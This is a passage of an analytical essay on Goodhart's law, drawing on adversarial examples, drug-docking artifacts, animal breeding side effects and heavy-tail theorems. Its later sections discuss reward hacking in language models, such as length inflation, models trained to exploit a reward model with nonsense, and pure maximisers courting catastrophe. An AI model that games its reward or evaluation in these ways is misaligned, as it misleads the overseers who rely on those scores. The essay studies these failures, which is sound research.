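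Measurements also suggest that geometry is not the main cause of the weakness in practice. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors for handwritten digits that covered 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a similar error rate had its mistakes only 1.3 away. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that the best networks under attack perform far below the limit that concentration implies. Prescott and colleagues later estimated that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, concentration would allow an imperfect classifier to resist small pixel changes on more than 93% of images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports about 71% for one highly resistant network.

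The argument does work for random noise, because the experimenter chooses its distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the isoperimetric inequality to this case. Suppose we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 150,000 pixel values in one photograph, and a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. At least half of the copies must then be within a distance of 0.23 of an image the classifier mislabels, even though the noise moved them about 39 from the original. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate under random noise and still be fooled by very small adversarial changes.

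Dimension still seems to matter for photographs, for unclear reasons. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same sets of images at four resolutions. They found that each class occupied such a small volume that the bound from Shafahi and colleagues became meaningless. Even so, higher resolution made the networks easier to fool. For one network trained to resist attack, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell about thirtyfold between the lowest and highest resolutions. The total distance needed rose only from 2.9 to 3.2, while the distance between images grew about sixfold. This is close to the pattern the isoperimetric inequality produces, although the data do not meet its assumptions.

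Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the cause lies more in the shape of the set of images the network accepts than in the shape of the data. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 dimensions. The images that a standard network confidently labels as cats vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, so almost any image is close to one of them. Among 18 networks, the ones that were harder to fool accepted images that varied in fewer dimensions. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't establish which causes which.

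Other explanations of adversarial examples may also be partly right. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a network that learns to classify the data well can still misclassify points close to the data, and that low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space leave many directions for such errors. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere results are a warning about geometry and probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

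### An error without an extreme

Russell's claim is about extreme values, but most adversarial examples don't have any. The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets an attack change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, so an attacked photograph looks like an ordinary one.

The isoperimetric inequality limits the distance to an error but does not determine the direction. A move of 7.1 standard deviations along a single dimension produces a very extreme candidate. The same move spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions changes each one by only 0.22 standard deviations. Suppose the score is wrong for candidates whose total over all 1,000 dimensions is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. Shifting each dimension of a typical candidate by 0.15 standard deviations is enough to reach this region, and it leaves the candidate well inside the thin shell where random candidates lie.

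Misclassified points can also have extreme coordinates. One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the two spheres separated them with a 500-axis ellipsoid. Most of the axes had the wrong length, but the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion, because the classification of a random point depends on all the axes and the errors in their lengths largely cancel. A directed search can prevent this cancellation by putting a point's entire length along one bad axis and leaving the other 499 coordinates at zero.

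Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. Photographs of cats typically score about 0.3 on a caption such as "an image of a cat". The researchers started from random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the score on similar captions, stopping as soon as it reached 0.6. The resulting images still looked like random noise to people, probably because the search had to change the starting noise so little, not because it pushed an ignored feature, resemblance to a real photograph, to an extreme.

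Limits on movement only partly protect against such errors. A system limited to a KL divergence of 10 nats can still make about three-quarters of its choices from a region that contains one in a million candidates. An auditor who checked each dimension for odd values could miss all of those choices. The same auditor would immediately spot the council's budget because 999 of its 1,000 lines are zero, even though the budget's score for road spending is perfectly accurate.

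## Evidence from drug screening, animal breeding and language models

Screening molecules by computer is close to pure best-of-n sampling, because the list of molecules exists before scoring starts. Breeders select again in every generation, and a company that trains a language model against a reward adjusts the model in the direction that raises the score. In each field, people have measured some features that the score leaves out.

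### Docking larger and larger libraries

Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body. A docking program predicts which molecules will bind to a given protein. It places a three-dimensional model of each molecule in a pocket of the protein, in hundreds or thousands of positions, and computes how well the molecule fits. The fit is a proxy for binding, which chemists can measure only by making the molecule and testing it. Since 2016, the libraries of molecules chemists can readily obtain have grown from 3.5 million to over 29 billion, mostly because suppliers now make molecules on request.

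In 2023 Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, examined how the top-scoring molecules change as a library grows. They docked hundreds of millions of molecules against one receptor and over a billion against each of two others. They then drew random subsets of 100,000 to over a billion molecules, 30 at each size, and looked at the best 5,000 molecules in each subset. Their scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the library's size and showed no sign of levelling off.

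The very best molecule's score rose faster than that because of scoring artifacts. When the researchers docked 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 were in the wrong tautomer, a form with a hydrogen atom in a place where the real molecule would seldom have it. Below the top 100,000, such artifacts almost vanished. The kind of artifact depended on the receptor. For the D4 dopamine receptor, most were molecules that the program had bent into strained shapes.

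Artifacts take over because their number grows with the library while the number of tests stays fixed. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact with a very high score, and the chemists can test 100 molecules. A library of a million contains ten artifacts, so at most 10% of the tests are wasted. A library of a billion contains 10,000, more than enough to fill the top 100. The group simulated this with normally distributed scores for ordinary molecules and two different distributions for the artifacts. Artifacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew with both distributions, even though one was uniform and so put a hard upper limit on their scores.

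The group's remedy was to pick molecules from further down the ranking as well as from the top 100. In the simulation, they took 20 from each of five bands, starting with the top 100, then the rest of the top 1,000, and so on down to the top million. If all 10,000 artifacts in the example ranked at the top, they would fill the first three bands, and the other two would supply 40 ordinary molecules. For large libraries in the simulation, spreading the picks cut the share of artifacts among them from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Chemists lose little by picking lower-ranked molecules, because the top million in a library of a billion may have nearly the same score.

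### Which features the docking score ignored

The wrong tautomers resemble the vinegar in Dantzig's diet, which scored well only because of an error in the data. The docking score has no term for "correct tautomer", but the incorrect form gets a better score than the molecule should get. Whether the tautomer is correct therefore affects the score, so these cases are not examples of a neglected feature drifting to an extreme.

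Similarity to biological molecules is a better example of an unscored dimension. Chemists had long believed that screening worked because their collections were full of molecules similar to metabolites, natural products and drugs. Shoichet's group measured this similarity by the share of structural features that two molecules have in common, where 1 means identical. Most molecules in the large library scored about 0.25. In five docking campaigns, the top-ranked molecules mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.35, not much higher than two random molecules would. Selecting a tiny fraction of a huge library by fit had hardly changed this similarity. The library itself had changed far more. Its share of molecules nearly identical to a biological one was 19,000 times lower than in the old collections. Someone comparing today's candidates with those of 20 years ago could easily mistake this change in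 the pool for an effect of selection.

Selecting molecules by score changed their electric charge much more than their biological resemblance, which barely changed, because charge affects binding and biological resemblance doesn't. AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys some antibiotics, has a pocket that attracts negatively charged molecules. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that such molecules made up over 96% of the top-scoring group in a screen of 1.7 billion molecules. In a later library of 13.2 billion, they made up only 2.7% of the total. This enrichment is appropriate, because almost all known inhibitors of the enzyme carry a negative charge.

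### Larger libraries still find more drugs

Larger libraries have yielded more real inhibitors, so the top-scoring molecules are not all artifacts. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC with an earlier one of 99 million. Chemists tested 1,521 molecules from the large screen and 44 from the small one. The large screen produced about fifty times as many inhibitors, and the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that worked) doubled, from 11.4% to 22.4% according to *Virtual screening. Validated*, a blog post about the study.

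The doubling is uncertain because the lower rate is based on five hits among 44 molecules, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 25%. The study found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. Its finding that hit rates rose steadily with docking score is more reliable because it draws on the much larger sample.

Mailhot and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between 187 high-scoring molecules from the library of 13.2 billion and the 187 best-scoring tested molecules from the screen of 1.7 billion. The larger library gave 27 inhibitors above a fairly demanding level of potency, and the smaller one gave 11. But the chemists also filtered and inspected the candidates, and considered only negatively charged ones. They spread their choices across the top one in 250,000 by score, because they had learned that artifacts start to appear in the top one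 in a million. So the result is evidence for harder selection by score combined with human checks, not for harder selection alone.

The same study shows that two searches with the same score threshold can select molecules that differ in properties the score doesn't measure. The group's new directed search method, ChemSTEP, docks a random sample, finds molecules similar to the best ones, docks those, and repeats. It found half of the high scorers after docking about 0.03% of the library. Potent inhibitors made up a larger share of the high scorers it found early than of all high scorers. Mailhot and colleagues suggest that molecules from large families of high scorers are more promising. This makes sense if many artifacts are unlike other high scorers, because a similarity-based search tends to reach such molecules late.

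Chemists can also check one score with another. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes a test in which researchers rescored 128 high-ranking molecules with a different method before making them. The second method flagged 39 as likely artifacts. None of these detectably inhibited AmpC, while 51 of the other 89 did. If the two methods' errors were unrelated and each affected one molecule in 100,000, a library of a billion would contain 10,000 artifacts of the first method but probably none shared by both methods.

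Real methods share some of their errors, and the choice of second method matters. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), one slower alternative flagged at most 24 of the artifacts and wrongly flagged nine real inhibitors, while another flagged 37 artifacts and no real inhibitors. Nobody had to know in advance which feature the first score got wrong, which is a large advantage over correcting errors one at a time because the artifacts differ from one protein to the next.

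### Correlated response

Breeders mate their best animals and then select again among the offspring. A trait that they ignore can change from one generation to the next because some of the genes that affect the scored trait also affect it, or because the genes for the two traits lie close together on a chromosome. This is a correlated response. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for the change in trait 2 per generation when breeders select on trait 1:

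CR = i · h₁ · h₂ · r<sub>g</sub> · σ₂

Here i is the intensity of selection, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average on trait 1. The heritabilities h₁² and h₂² are the shares of variance in traits 1 and 2 that come from genetic differences. The genetic correlation r<sub>g</sub> is the correlation between the two traits' genetic values, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2.

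Parents that exceed the average for trait 1 by i standard deviations do so partly because of luck and good feeding, so their genetic value for that trait is only i·h₁ genetic standard deviations above average. Their genetic value for trait 2 differs from the average by r<sub>g</sub> times as many genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by h₂σ₂, the genetic standard deviation of trait 2, converts this difference to the units of trait 2 and gives the formula.

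Suppose breeders keep the heaviest 10% of chickens as parents, so that i is about 1.75, and the heritability of growth is 0.4, roughly the figure Rauw and colleagues give. Suppose also that leg strength has a heritability of 0.1 and a genetic correlation of −0.3 with growth. Growth then rises by 0.7 standard deviations per generation, and leg strength falls by about 0.1, which is too little to notice in a year. If the quantities in the formula stayed constant for 40 generations, growth would rise by 28 standard deviations and leg strength would fall by about 4.

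Breeding can also move a trait that has no visible correlation with the score. The correlation that breeders observe among their animals is

r<sub>p</sub> = h₁h₂r<sub>g</sub> + e₁e₂r<sub>e</sub>,

where e² is 1 − h² for each trait and r<sub>e</sub> is the correlation due to the environment. In the example, the genetic part is −0.06. If good care makes birds both heavier and stronger, with an r<sub>e</sub> of only 0.08, the environmental part is +0.06 and the observed correlation is zero. A farmer who picked the heaviest bird in the barn would, on average, get a bird with ordinary legs. But its chicks inherit the genes without the good care, so leg strength would still fall by 0.1 standard deviations per generation.

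### Past the range of the original population

Forty rounds of selection can take a population far beyond any animal in the original population. Suppose, for example, that a trait depends on 1,000 genes, each with a "plus" version that adds one unit and is carried by half the animals. Animals have 500 plus versions on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The best of a million has about 577. An animal with 750 is nearly 16 standard deviations above the average, so breeders could never find one by searching the original flock.

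Breeders can produce one by mating animals that have different plus versions. Selection makes each plus version slightly more common, and mating reshuffles them into new combinations. Once the plus versions reach a frequency of 75%, an average animal has 750 of them. The standard deviation is still about 14, so breeders have almost as much variation to select from as at the start. In this model, progress stops only when nearly every animal has nearly every plus version, which puts the average about 32 of the original standard deviations above where it started.

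Long-running breeding experiments are consistent with this. Since 1957, researchers in Virginia have bred two lines of chickens from the same stock, selecting one for high weight at 56 days and the other for low weight. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports an eightfold difference in weight after 40 generations and a sixteenfold difference by the 57th. In Illinois, breeders have selected maize for high or low oil content since 1896. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, the low lines have stopped at almost 0% oil, which is a limit in the sense used earlier. The high lines are extreme but have not reached a limit, since they were still responding to selection after 100 generations. At least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, and none accounted for more than 2% of it.

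### Chickens of 1957, 1978 and 2005

Chickens allow a similar comparison because some flocks have been kept without selection. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised two strains, unselected since 1957 and 1978, alongside a commercial meat chicken from 2005. They gave 180 birds of each strain the same modern feed, so the differences between the strains are mostly genetic.

| | 1957 | 1978 | 2005 |
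|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days (grams) | 905 | 1,808 | 4,202 |
| Feed per gram of growth, to 42 days (grams) | 2.88 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| Feed per gram of breast meat (grams) | 28.2 | 17.0 | 9.4 |

The researchers' growth curves give an average mature weight of 2.4 kilograms for the 1957 strain, with a standard deviation of 0.43 kilograms between birds, and 7.1 kilograms for the 2005 strain. The average 2005 bird is 11 standard deviations above the 1957 average. If mature weight were normally distributed, a breeder would have had to examine about 10<sup>28</sup> birds of the 1957 strain to find one that heavy.

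All three rows of the table describe traits that breeders wanted to improve. They did not select directly on the heart, whose weight grows roughly as the three-quarters power of body weight, so heavier birds have less heart per kilogram of body weight. The modern birds' hearts follow nearly the same curve as those of the 1957 strain. But because modern birds are more than four times as heavy at 56 days, they have about a third less heart per kilogram than 1957 birds of the same age. Selection made the birds heavier with little change in the relation between heart weight and body weight, much as best-of-n sampling leaves other features unchanged among candidates with a given score. The breast muscle, which breeders did select on, departed from its old curve and became much larger relative to the body.

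A smaller heart relative to body weight is not by itself a disease. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a review of the birds' circulation, explains that larger muscles need more oxygen and can overload the heart in susceptible birds. However, it warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes heart failure.

*Fighting Fat With Fat* reports that selection for rapid growth inadvertently made chickens fatter, and that breeders later suppressed part of the increase by refining their selection. The Alberta birds show the same pattern. For their size, the 1978 birds had more abdominal fat than the 1957 birds, and the 2005 birds had less than the 1978 birds. Fat wastes feed, so once breeders began to select for feed efficiency, fat lowered a bird's score. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that breeding hens'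 body fat has fallen by about half in 30 years, and warns that this leanness may itself have unintended consequences. It also notes that companies select their female lines for reproduction as well as growth, so fertility is a scored trait in modern breeding.

### How far the side effects went

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 reports of problems in selected animals. The table gives some of their clearer comparisons. The last column converts the two percentages into a shift in underlying risk, measured in standard deviations. This conversion relies on a common assumption in genetics, that each problem appears when a normally distributed underlying risk crosses a threshold.

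| Selected animals | Comparison animals | Problem | Selected | Comparison | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chickens, 1991 | Strain from 1957 | Abnormal cartilage in the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| Commercial chickens, 1991 | Strain from 1957 | Death by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% | 0.7 |
| Chickens bred for high weight | Chickens bred for low weight | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% | 1.0 |
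| Turkeys bred for high weight | Unselected turkeys | Death in an outbreak of erysipelas | 11.8% | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| Boars bred for lean growth | Unselected boars | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% | 0.4 |

These shifts are small compared with the 11 standard deviations in mature weight, although the strains and dates differ. None would put the average selected animal outside the old range. The harm can still be severe. A shift of two standard deviations in underlying risk raised the share of birds with a leg disorder from one in 80 to nearly half.

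The table is not a fair sample of unscored traits, because Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects. They say that desirable ones probably exist too. The evidence is weaker for cattle than for poultry. In one experiment with 20 cows, those from a line selected for milk took 217 days to conceive again after calving, and unselected cows took 74. In another, with 1,056 Jersey cows, the figures were 110 and 99 days. A third experiment found no significant difference in the trend. Rauw and colleagues attribute the difference between species partly to how breeders selected. For a long time, poultry breeders selected intensely on almost nothing but weight, and chickens have short generations. Cattle and pig breeders selected less intensely, on more traits and over fewer generations.

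The choice of score also mattered within one species. Severe leg lesions affected 28% of male chickens from a line selected for weight, but 3% of those from a line selected to need little feed per gram of growth.

### A limited supply of food and oxygen

Correlated response describes how traits change together but doesn't explain why so many of the changes are harmful. Rauw and colleagues favour the explanation that an animal has limited resources to divide among growth, reproduction, movement and defence against disease. Selecting for production directs more of these resources to production, and the researchers expect traits missing from the breeding goal to lose resources first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem rests on the same argument, which the biologists reached independently.

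Some evidence from animal breeding fits the idea that selection can push unscored traits to extremes. Modern chickens' muscles compete with the rest of the body for oxygen, and high-yielding cows draw on their own fat early in lactation because they cannot eat enough. Chicks selected for high weight even reach a limit on appetite, which nobody scored directly. When researchers force-fed day-old chicks, those from a low-weight line could take 150% more than they chose to eat, while those from a high-weight line were already eating as much as their digestive systems could hold.

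Some studies in the review found that cows with genes for more milk had a lower risk of ovarian cysts and of a displaced stomach. A shared budget, in which production simply takes resources from health, would not predict this. Genes with several unrelated effects could produce both favourable and unfavourable changes.

Health also stayed above its lower limit, although under the theorem unscored attributes should fall to theirs. A chicken that dies early produces no meat or offspring, so selection always favors survival to some extent, even when breeders don't score it. As with the birds on the farm's fallow land, this protection lasts only while production depends on the unscored attribute, so it fails when breeders find a substitute. Male turkeys became too heavy to mate without injuring the hens, which would normally have stopped the selection for weight. Breeders switched to artificial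 insemination, and the turkeys kept getting heavier.

### Length and format in language models

It is harder to say whether a feature is unscored with language models. Unlike a breeder's scale, which responds only to weight, a reward model takes the whole answer as input, so its score can depend on length, headings, tone or any other feature of the text, including ones its designers never meant to reward.

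Suppose, for example, that a language model's ordinary answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, and that length and reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4. The best of 64 answers would then average about 275 words. Reinforcement learning that stops 10 nats from the original model, and gains as much reward as that distance allows, would raise the average to about 343. These figures would be the same whether the reward model rewards length itself or rewards other qualities that longer answers have more of. Length is mistakenly part of the score in the first case, as with the wrong tautomer, and is unscored but correlated with the reward in the second, as with the chicken's heart.

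Researchers can test whether the reward depends on length itself by changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same. They can also compare the trained model's answers with answers from the original model that received the same reward. Best-of-n sampling does not change the distribution of other features among answers with the same reward, so if the trained model's answers are still longer, training has added length that the reward does not explain. This comparison works only while the original model sometimes produces answers with equally high rewards.

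The drops in accuracy that *From Curiosity to Caution* reports are probably examples of the first kind of case. As in docking, the search had found errors in the score, and staying close to ordinary candidates protected against them.

### Variety

Variety is unscored in a stricter sense. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot reward variety, which is a feature of the language model's whole distribution of answers. Whether training reduces variety depends on the kind of reward and on the algorithm.

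In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>R/β</sup>, where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward and the other features are jointly normal, the average reward rises and the averages of other features, such as length, may also shift, but every standard deviation stays the same.

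For tasks with a checkable answer, the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With the penalty, the ideal result makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor. If the original model solved a problem by algebra three times as often as by a diagram, the trained model would too. Without the penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so the training algorithm determines the mixture, much as a solver determines the value of a free variable in a linear program. An algorithm that reinforces whichever correct answer it happens to draw first can produce a model that gives only that answer.

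This may be why the loss of variety reported in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* depended on the algorithm. Engineers may therefore be able to keep a model's answers varied by changing the algorithm, with little or no loss of reward, whereas chicken breeders who want stronger legs usually have to accept slower growth.

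## Whether the argument needs heavy tails

The main theorems about very strong selection concern errors in the score, like the wrong tautomers in docking, not features the score leaves out, like the chickens' hearts. The theorems' predictions depend on the errors' tails.

### The tail argument

Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and consider the candidates whose score is at least t. They prove that as t grows,

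E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V],

so the selected candidates end up no better on average than random ones. The proof requires V and X to be independent and V to have a finite average. The error must be heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual: when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them nearly always accounts for it. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X, by a factor that grows faster than t.

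A second theorem covers errors whose tails shrink so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for a normal distribution. With such errors, the average V among the selected candidates rises without limit if V has no upper limit. Neither theorem covers exponential errors, which are light-tailed but keep this ratio constant. In the table, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the error.

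| Error | Average value of the top one in a million |
|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 | 3.5 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 1.0 |
| Heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x | 0.002 |

Harder selection would raise the first figure, leave the second at 1 and bring the third closer to zero. So selection can stop improving the value beyond a certain point even when the error is light-tailed.

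Even normal errors can do this if they depend on the value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest scores then nearly all come from candidates with middling values and large errors, so the average value can't rise above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a candidate with a value near 1 needs slightly less error to reach a given score.)

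A limit on KL divergence also gives less protection when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a language model's errors have a 1/x² chance of exceeding x, so that they average 2. Training could multiply the chance of an error above one million by ten million, and such errors would still occur in only one answer in 100,000. The average error would rise to about 22, but the KL divergence would be only 0.00015 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for picking the better of two answers. Best-of-n sampling could not produce such a change unless n were at least ten million, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

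Kwa and colleagues suspect that a KL limit can even act as a shared budget. A system at the limit can make its rare errors more severe only by making them less often or by lowering the quality of its other answers. Lowering that quality reduces the score less when the score is already very high.

### When the error depends on the value

V and X are often related when the score leaves out something that matters. Suppose the firm's true value, V, is speed plus twice patience, both measured in standard deviations, and it scores only speed. The error, X, is the score minus V, which is minus twice patience. Patience is in both V and X and cancels when they are added to give the score, so V and X are always correlated here.

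Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, they prove that for large t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, so the fraction is positive and the value rises without limit. Among the selected candidates, the correlation between score and value still tends to zero. They call this case benign because the candidates keep getting better, even though the score stops distinguishing between good ones.

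Without their assumption, the fraction can be negative. If speed and patience have correlation r, the fraction equals 1 + 2r. With r = −0.3, the fastest of a million typists is 1.5 standard deviations less patient than average, but the value is still 1.9 higher than average. With r = −0.6, patience is 2.9 standard deviations lower and the value is 1.0 lower. Strong selection can therefore lower the value even when every variable is normal. But a + c is the covariance between the value and the score, so in the normal case selection lowers the value only if the score was negatively correlated with it from the start. The firm could discover that by studying a few hundred ordinary applicants.

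In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the value is exponential with an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the value is small. Selecting for higher scores drives the average value toward its minimum of zero. In one version, about one candidate in 900 scores above 30, and those candidates have an average value of about 1/900. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that as the required score rises, the value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. But fewer candidates reach a given score when the tail is lighter, and the top one in 900 have an average value of about 1/900 in every version. Because its tail is heavy, the error dominates the score, and its dependence on the value then determines how low the winners' values are.

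### An extreme error and an extreme feature

An extreme error is part of the score, unlike an extreme value on an ignored feature. Two cases show that either can occur without the other.

In the first, the firm plans a receptionist's day with a linear program that maximises the share of the day spent typing. The rest of the day goes to visitors. The firm measures typing perfectly, and every quantity lies between 0 and 1, so none has a heavy tail. The program still gives visitors no time. It doesn't draw divisions of the day at random, so the result doesn't depend on how common each division is.

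In the second, the firm tests a million applicants on a faulty machine. The fault adds a random amount to each score, unrelated to anything about the applicant, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x. The winner's score will typically be around 1,000, nearly all of it from the fault. On average, the winner is only 0.002 standard deviations faster than a random applicant, and no different in patience, punctuality, honesty or any other trait the test ignores.

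The harm also differs. The firm with the faulty machine has wasted a million tests but gets as good a receptionist as it would have by choosing at random, whereas the firm with the linear program can end up far worse off than if it had divided the day at random.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) combine the two arguments in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that avoiding the worst outcomes requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. They consider this unlikely for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. But having many dimensions does not alone make a tail heavy. Suppose the error is the sum of 1,000 independent contributions, each uniform between 0 and 1. The sum is close to normal, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 9, and the largest of a million draws is about 544. A directed search that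 controls the contributions could raise the sum to 1,000. So Maier and colleagues may be right about the danger of strong optimisation, but in this example the danger comes from the range of the error, not its tail.

### The same ranking with different tails

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the candidates. If the firm replaced every positive test score with its logarithm, it would hire the same person, even though the logarithms of heavy-tailed scores can be light-tailed. So the tail of the score alone cannot determine how best-of-n affects an ignored feature. The tail theorems avoid this problem because they compare the tail of the error with the tail of the value, and how those two tails compare affects the ranking.

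Reinforcement learning, by contrast, responds to the size of the score. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on rewards raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking but makes the tails heavier. With a KL penalty, the answers improved at first and then became much worse, as judged by a stronger reward model not used in training. The researchers also tried penalties based on Rényi divergence, which respond more strongly when a few answers become many times as likely. With these, quality typically rose and then levelled off. Raising rewards to a high power also makes the largest ones bigger relative to the penalty, so stronger optimisation may explain part of the decline.

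Zhang and colleagues also proved that under best-of-n, the average reward grows no faster than a power of log n, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This limits how far the score can rise but doesn't guarantee that the value rises with it. With the faulty machine, best-of-n stays within such limits and still achieves almost nothing.

Open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but a directed search can produce heavy tails that ordinary samples do not show. Kwa and colleagues searched one reward model for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards, but the strings they found were too improbable to be useful. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to exploit a different reward model, letting it produce nonsense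 if nonsense scored well. With a KL penalty, the rewards came to have a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell.

### Convex regions and light tails

When the search is random, the chance of landing near a corner is a tail probability. In the city council's budget, for example, this is the chance that roads receive nearly all the money.

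For most linear scores, geometry makes such chances tiny. Klartag, in *A Central Limit Theorem for Convex Sets*, considers random points in any convex region, rescaled so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and equally spread. He proves that in many dimensions, nearly every linear score is close to normally distributed. The classical central limit theorem gives a similar result for sums of many independent quantities, but Klartag assumes convexity instead of independence. His proof relies on the thin shell described earlier, because most linear scores are close to normal exactly when nearly all candidates lie at about the same distance from the average.

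This closeness is not enough to predict the best of a million draws, because one-in-a-million events could become much more common without noticeably changing the overall distribution. Eldan and Klartag (2007), in *Pointwise Estimates for Marginals of Convex Bodies*, proved the stronger result that the ratio of the score's density to the normal density stays close to 1 out to a distance that grows as a power of the number of dimensions n. The power is very small, though. One step in the proof covers only distances below n<sup>1/40</sup>, about 1.2 standard deviations when n is 1,000.

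A cruder bound in Klartag's paper applies to every linear score. The chance that a score falls more than t standard deviations from the average is at most 2e<sup>−t/10</sup>, so no linear score on a bounded convex region is heavy-tailed, however many dimensions there are. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovasz-Simonovits conjecture* (2026) extends this conclusion to curved scores. The conjecture implies that, after the same rescaling, every Lipschitz function with L = 1 has variance below a fixed constant and tails that shrink at least exponentially.

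Klartag's theorem also covers several linear features at once, so the score and the ignored feature are close to jointly normal for most pairs of features. The earlier results for best-of-n sampling from normal dimensions therefore roughly apply to convex regions too. Under random sampling, the shape of these regions is evidence against extreme values in most ignored features.

But people don't choose features at random. Klartag points out that a single dimension of a cube is never close to normal, since it stays uniform no matter how many other dimensions there are. The council's spending on roads is also not close to normal. Its distribution is nearly exponential, which is why the best of a million budgets was 13 standard deviations above average instead of 4.9.

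Convexity also matters. In *On Gaussian Marginals of Uniformly Convex Bodies*, Milman recounts Sudakov's result that, for much more general distributions, most linear scores follow roughly the same mixture of normal distributions. Such a mixture can have heavy tails. Suppose each dimension is a normal variable multiplied by a shared hidden factor that is occasionally very large. If each dimension then follows the heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a one-in-a-million score on one dimension is about 60 standard deviations above average. Candidates with that score have about 42 times the usual spread on every other dimension, even though the dimensions are uncorrelated. In this case, selecting high scorers from a random sample pushes ignored features to extremes without a budget or a directed search.

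### The geometric argument in three premises

The geometric argument can be stated without mentioning tails:

1. The ignored feature is tied to the score, by a trade-off or a correlation.
2. The search can follow this tie far enough to make the feature extreme.
3. The feature matters, and the harm from its change outweighs the benefit from a higher score.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive a trade-off of the first kind from limited effort. In their model, an AI system divides its effort among several kinds of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that each uncovered kind gets at most as much effort as it would in the best division. The strongest objection to the first premise is that the tie may be favourable. Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning may improve both accuracy, which the evaluation covers,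 and coherence, which it doesn't. They reply that some shortfall remains unless the uncovered qualities are perfectly correlated with covered ones. But a quality can fall short of its ideal level and still be better than before the optimisation.

The second premise is doubtful for any system that does not purely maximise the score. Wang and Huang's system gives a weight λ to the score and 1 − λ to the real goal. Suppose two kinds of quality matter equally, each grows as the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. The unscored kind should get half the effort, but it gets 20% if λ is 0.5, 1% if λ is 0.9, and nothing only if λ is 1. A pure maximiser is much more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concludes that a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe unless the designers specify its proxy with an astronomical amount of information.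 Heavy tails can satisfy the second premise, as the hidden factor does, but a directed search can also satisfy it in a region where nothing has a tail.

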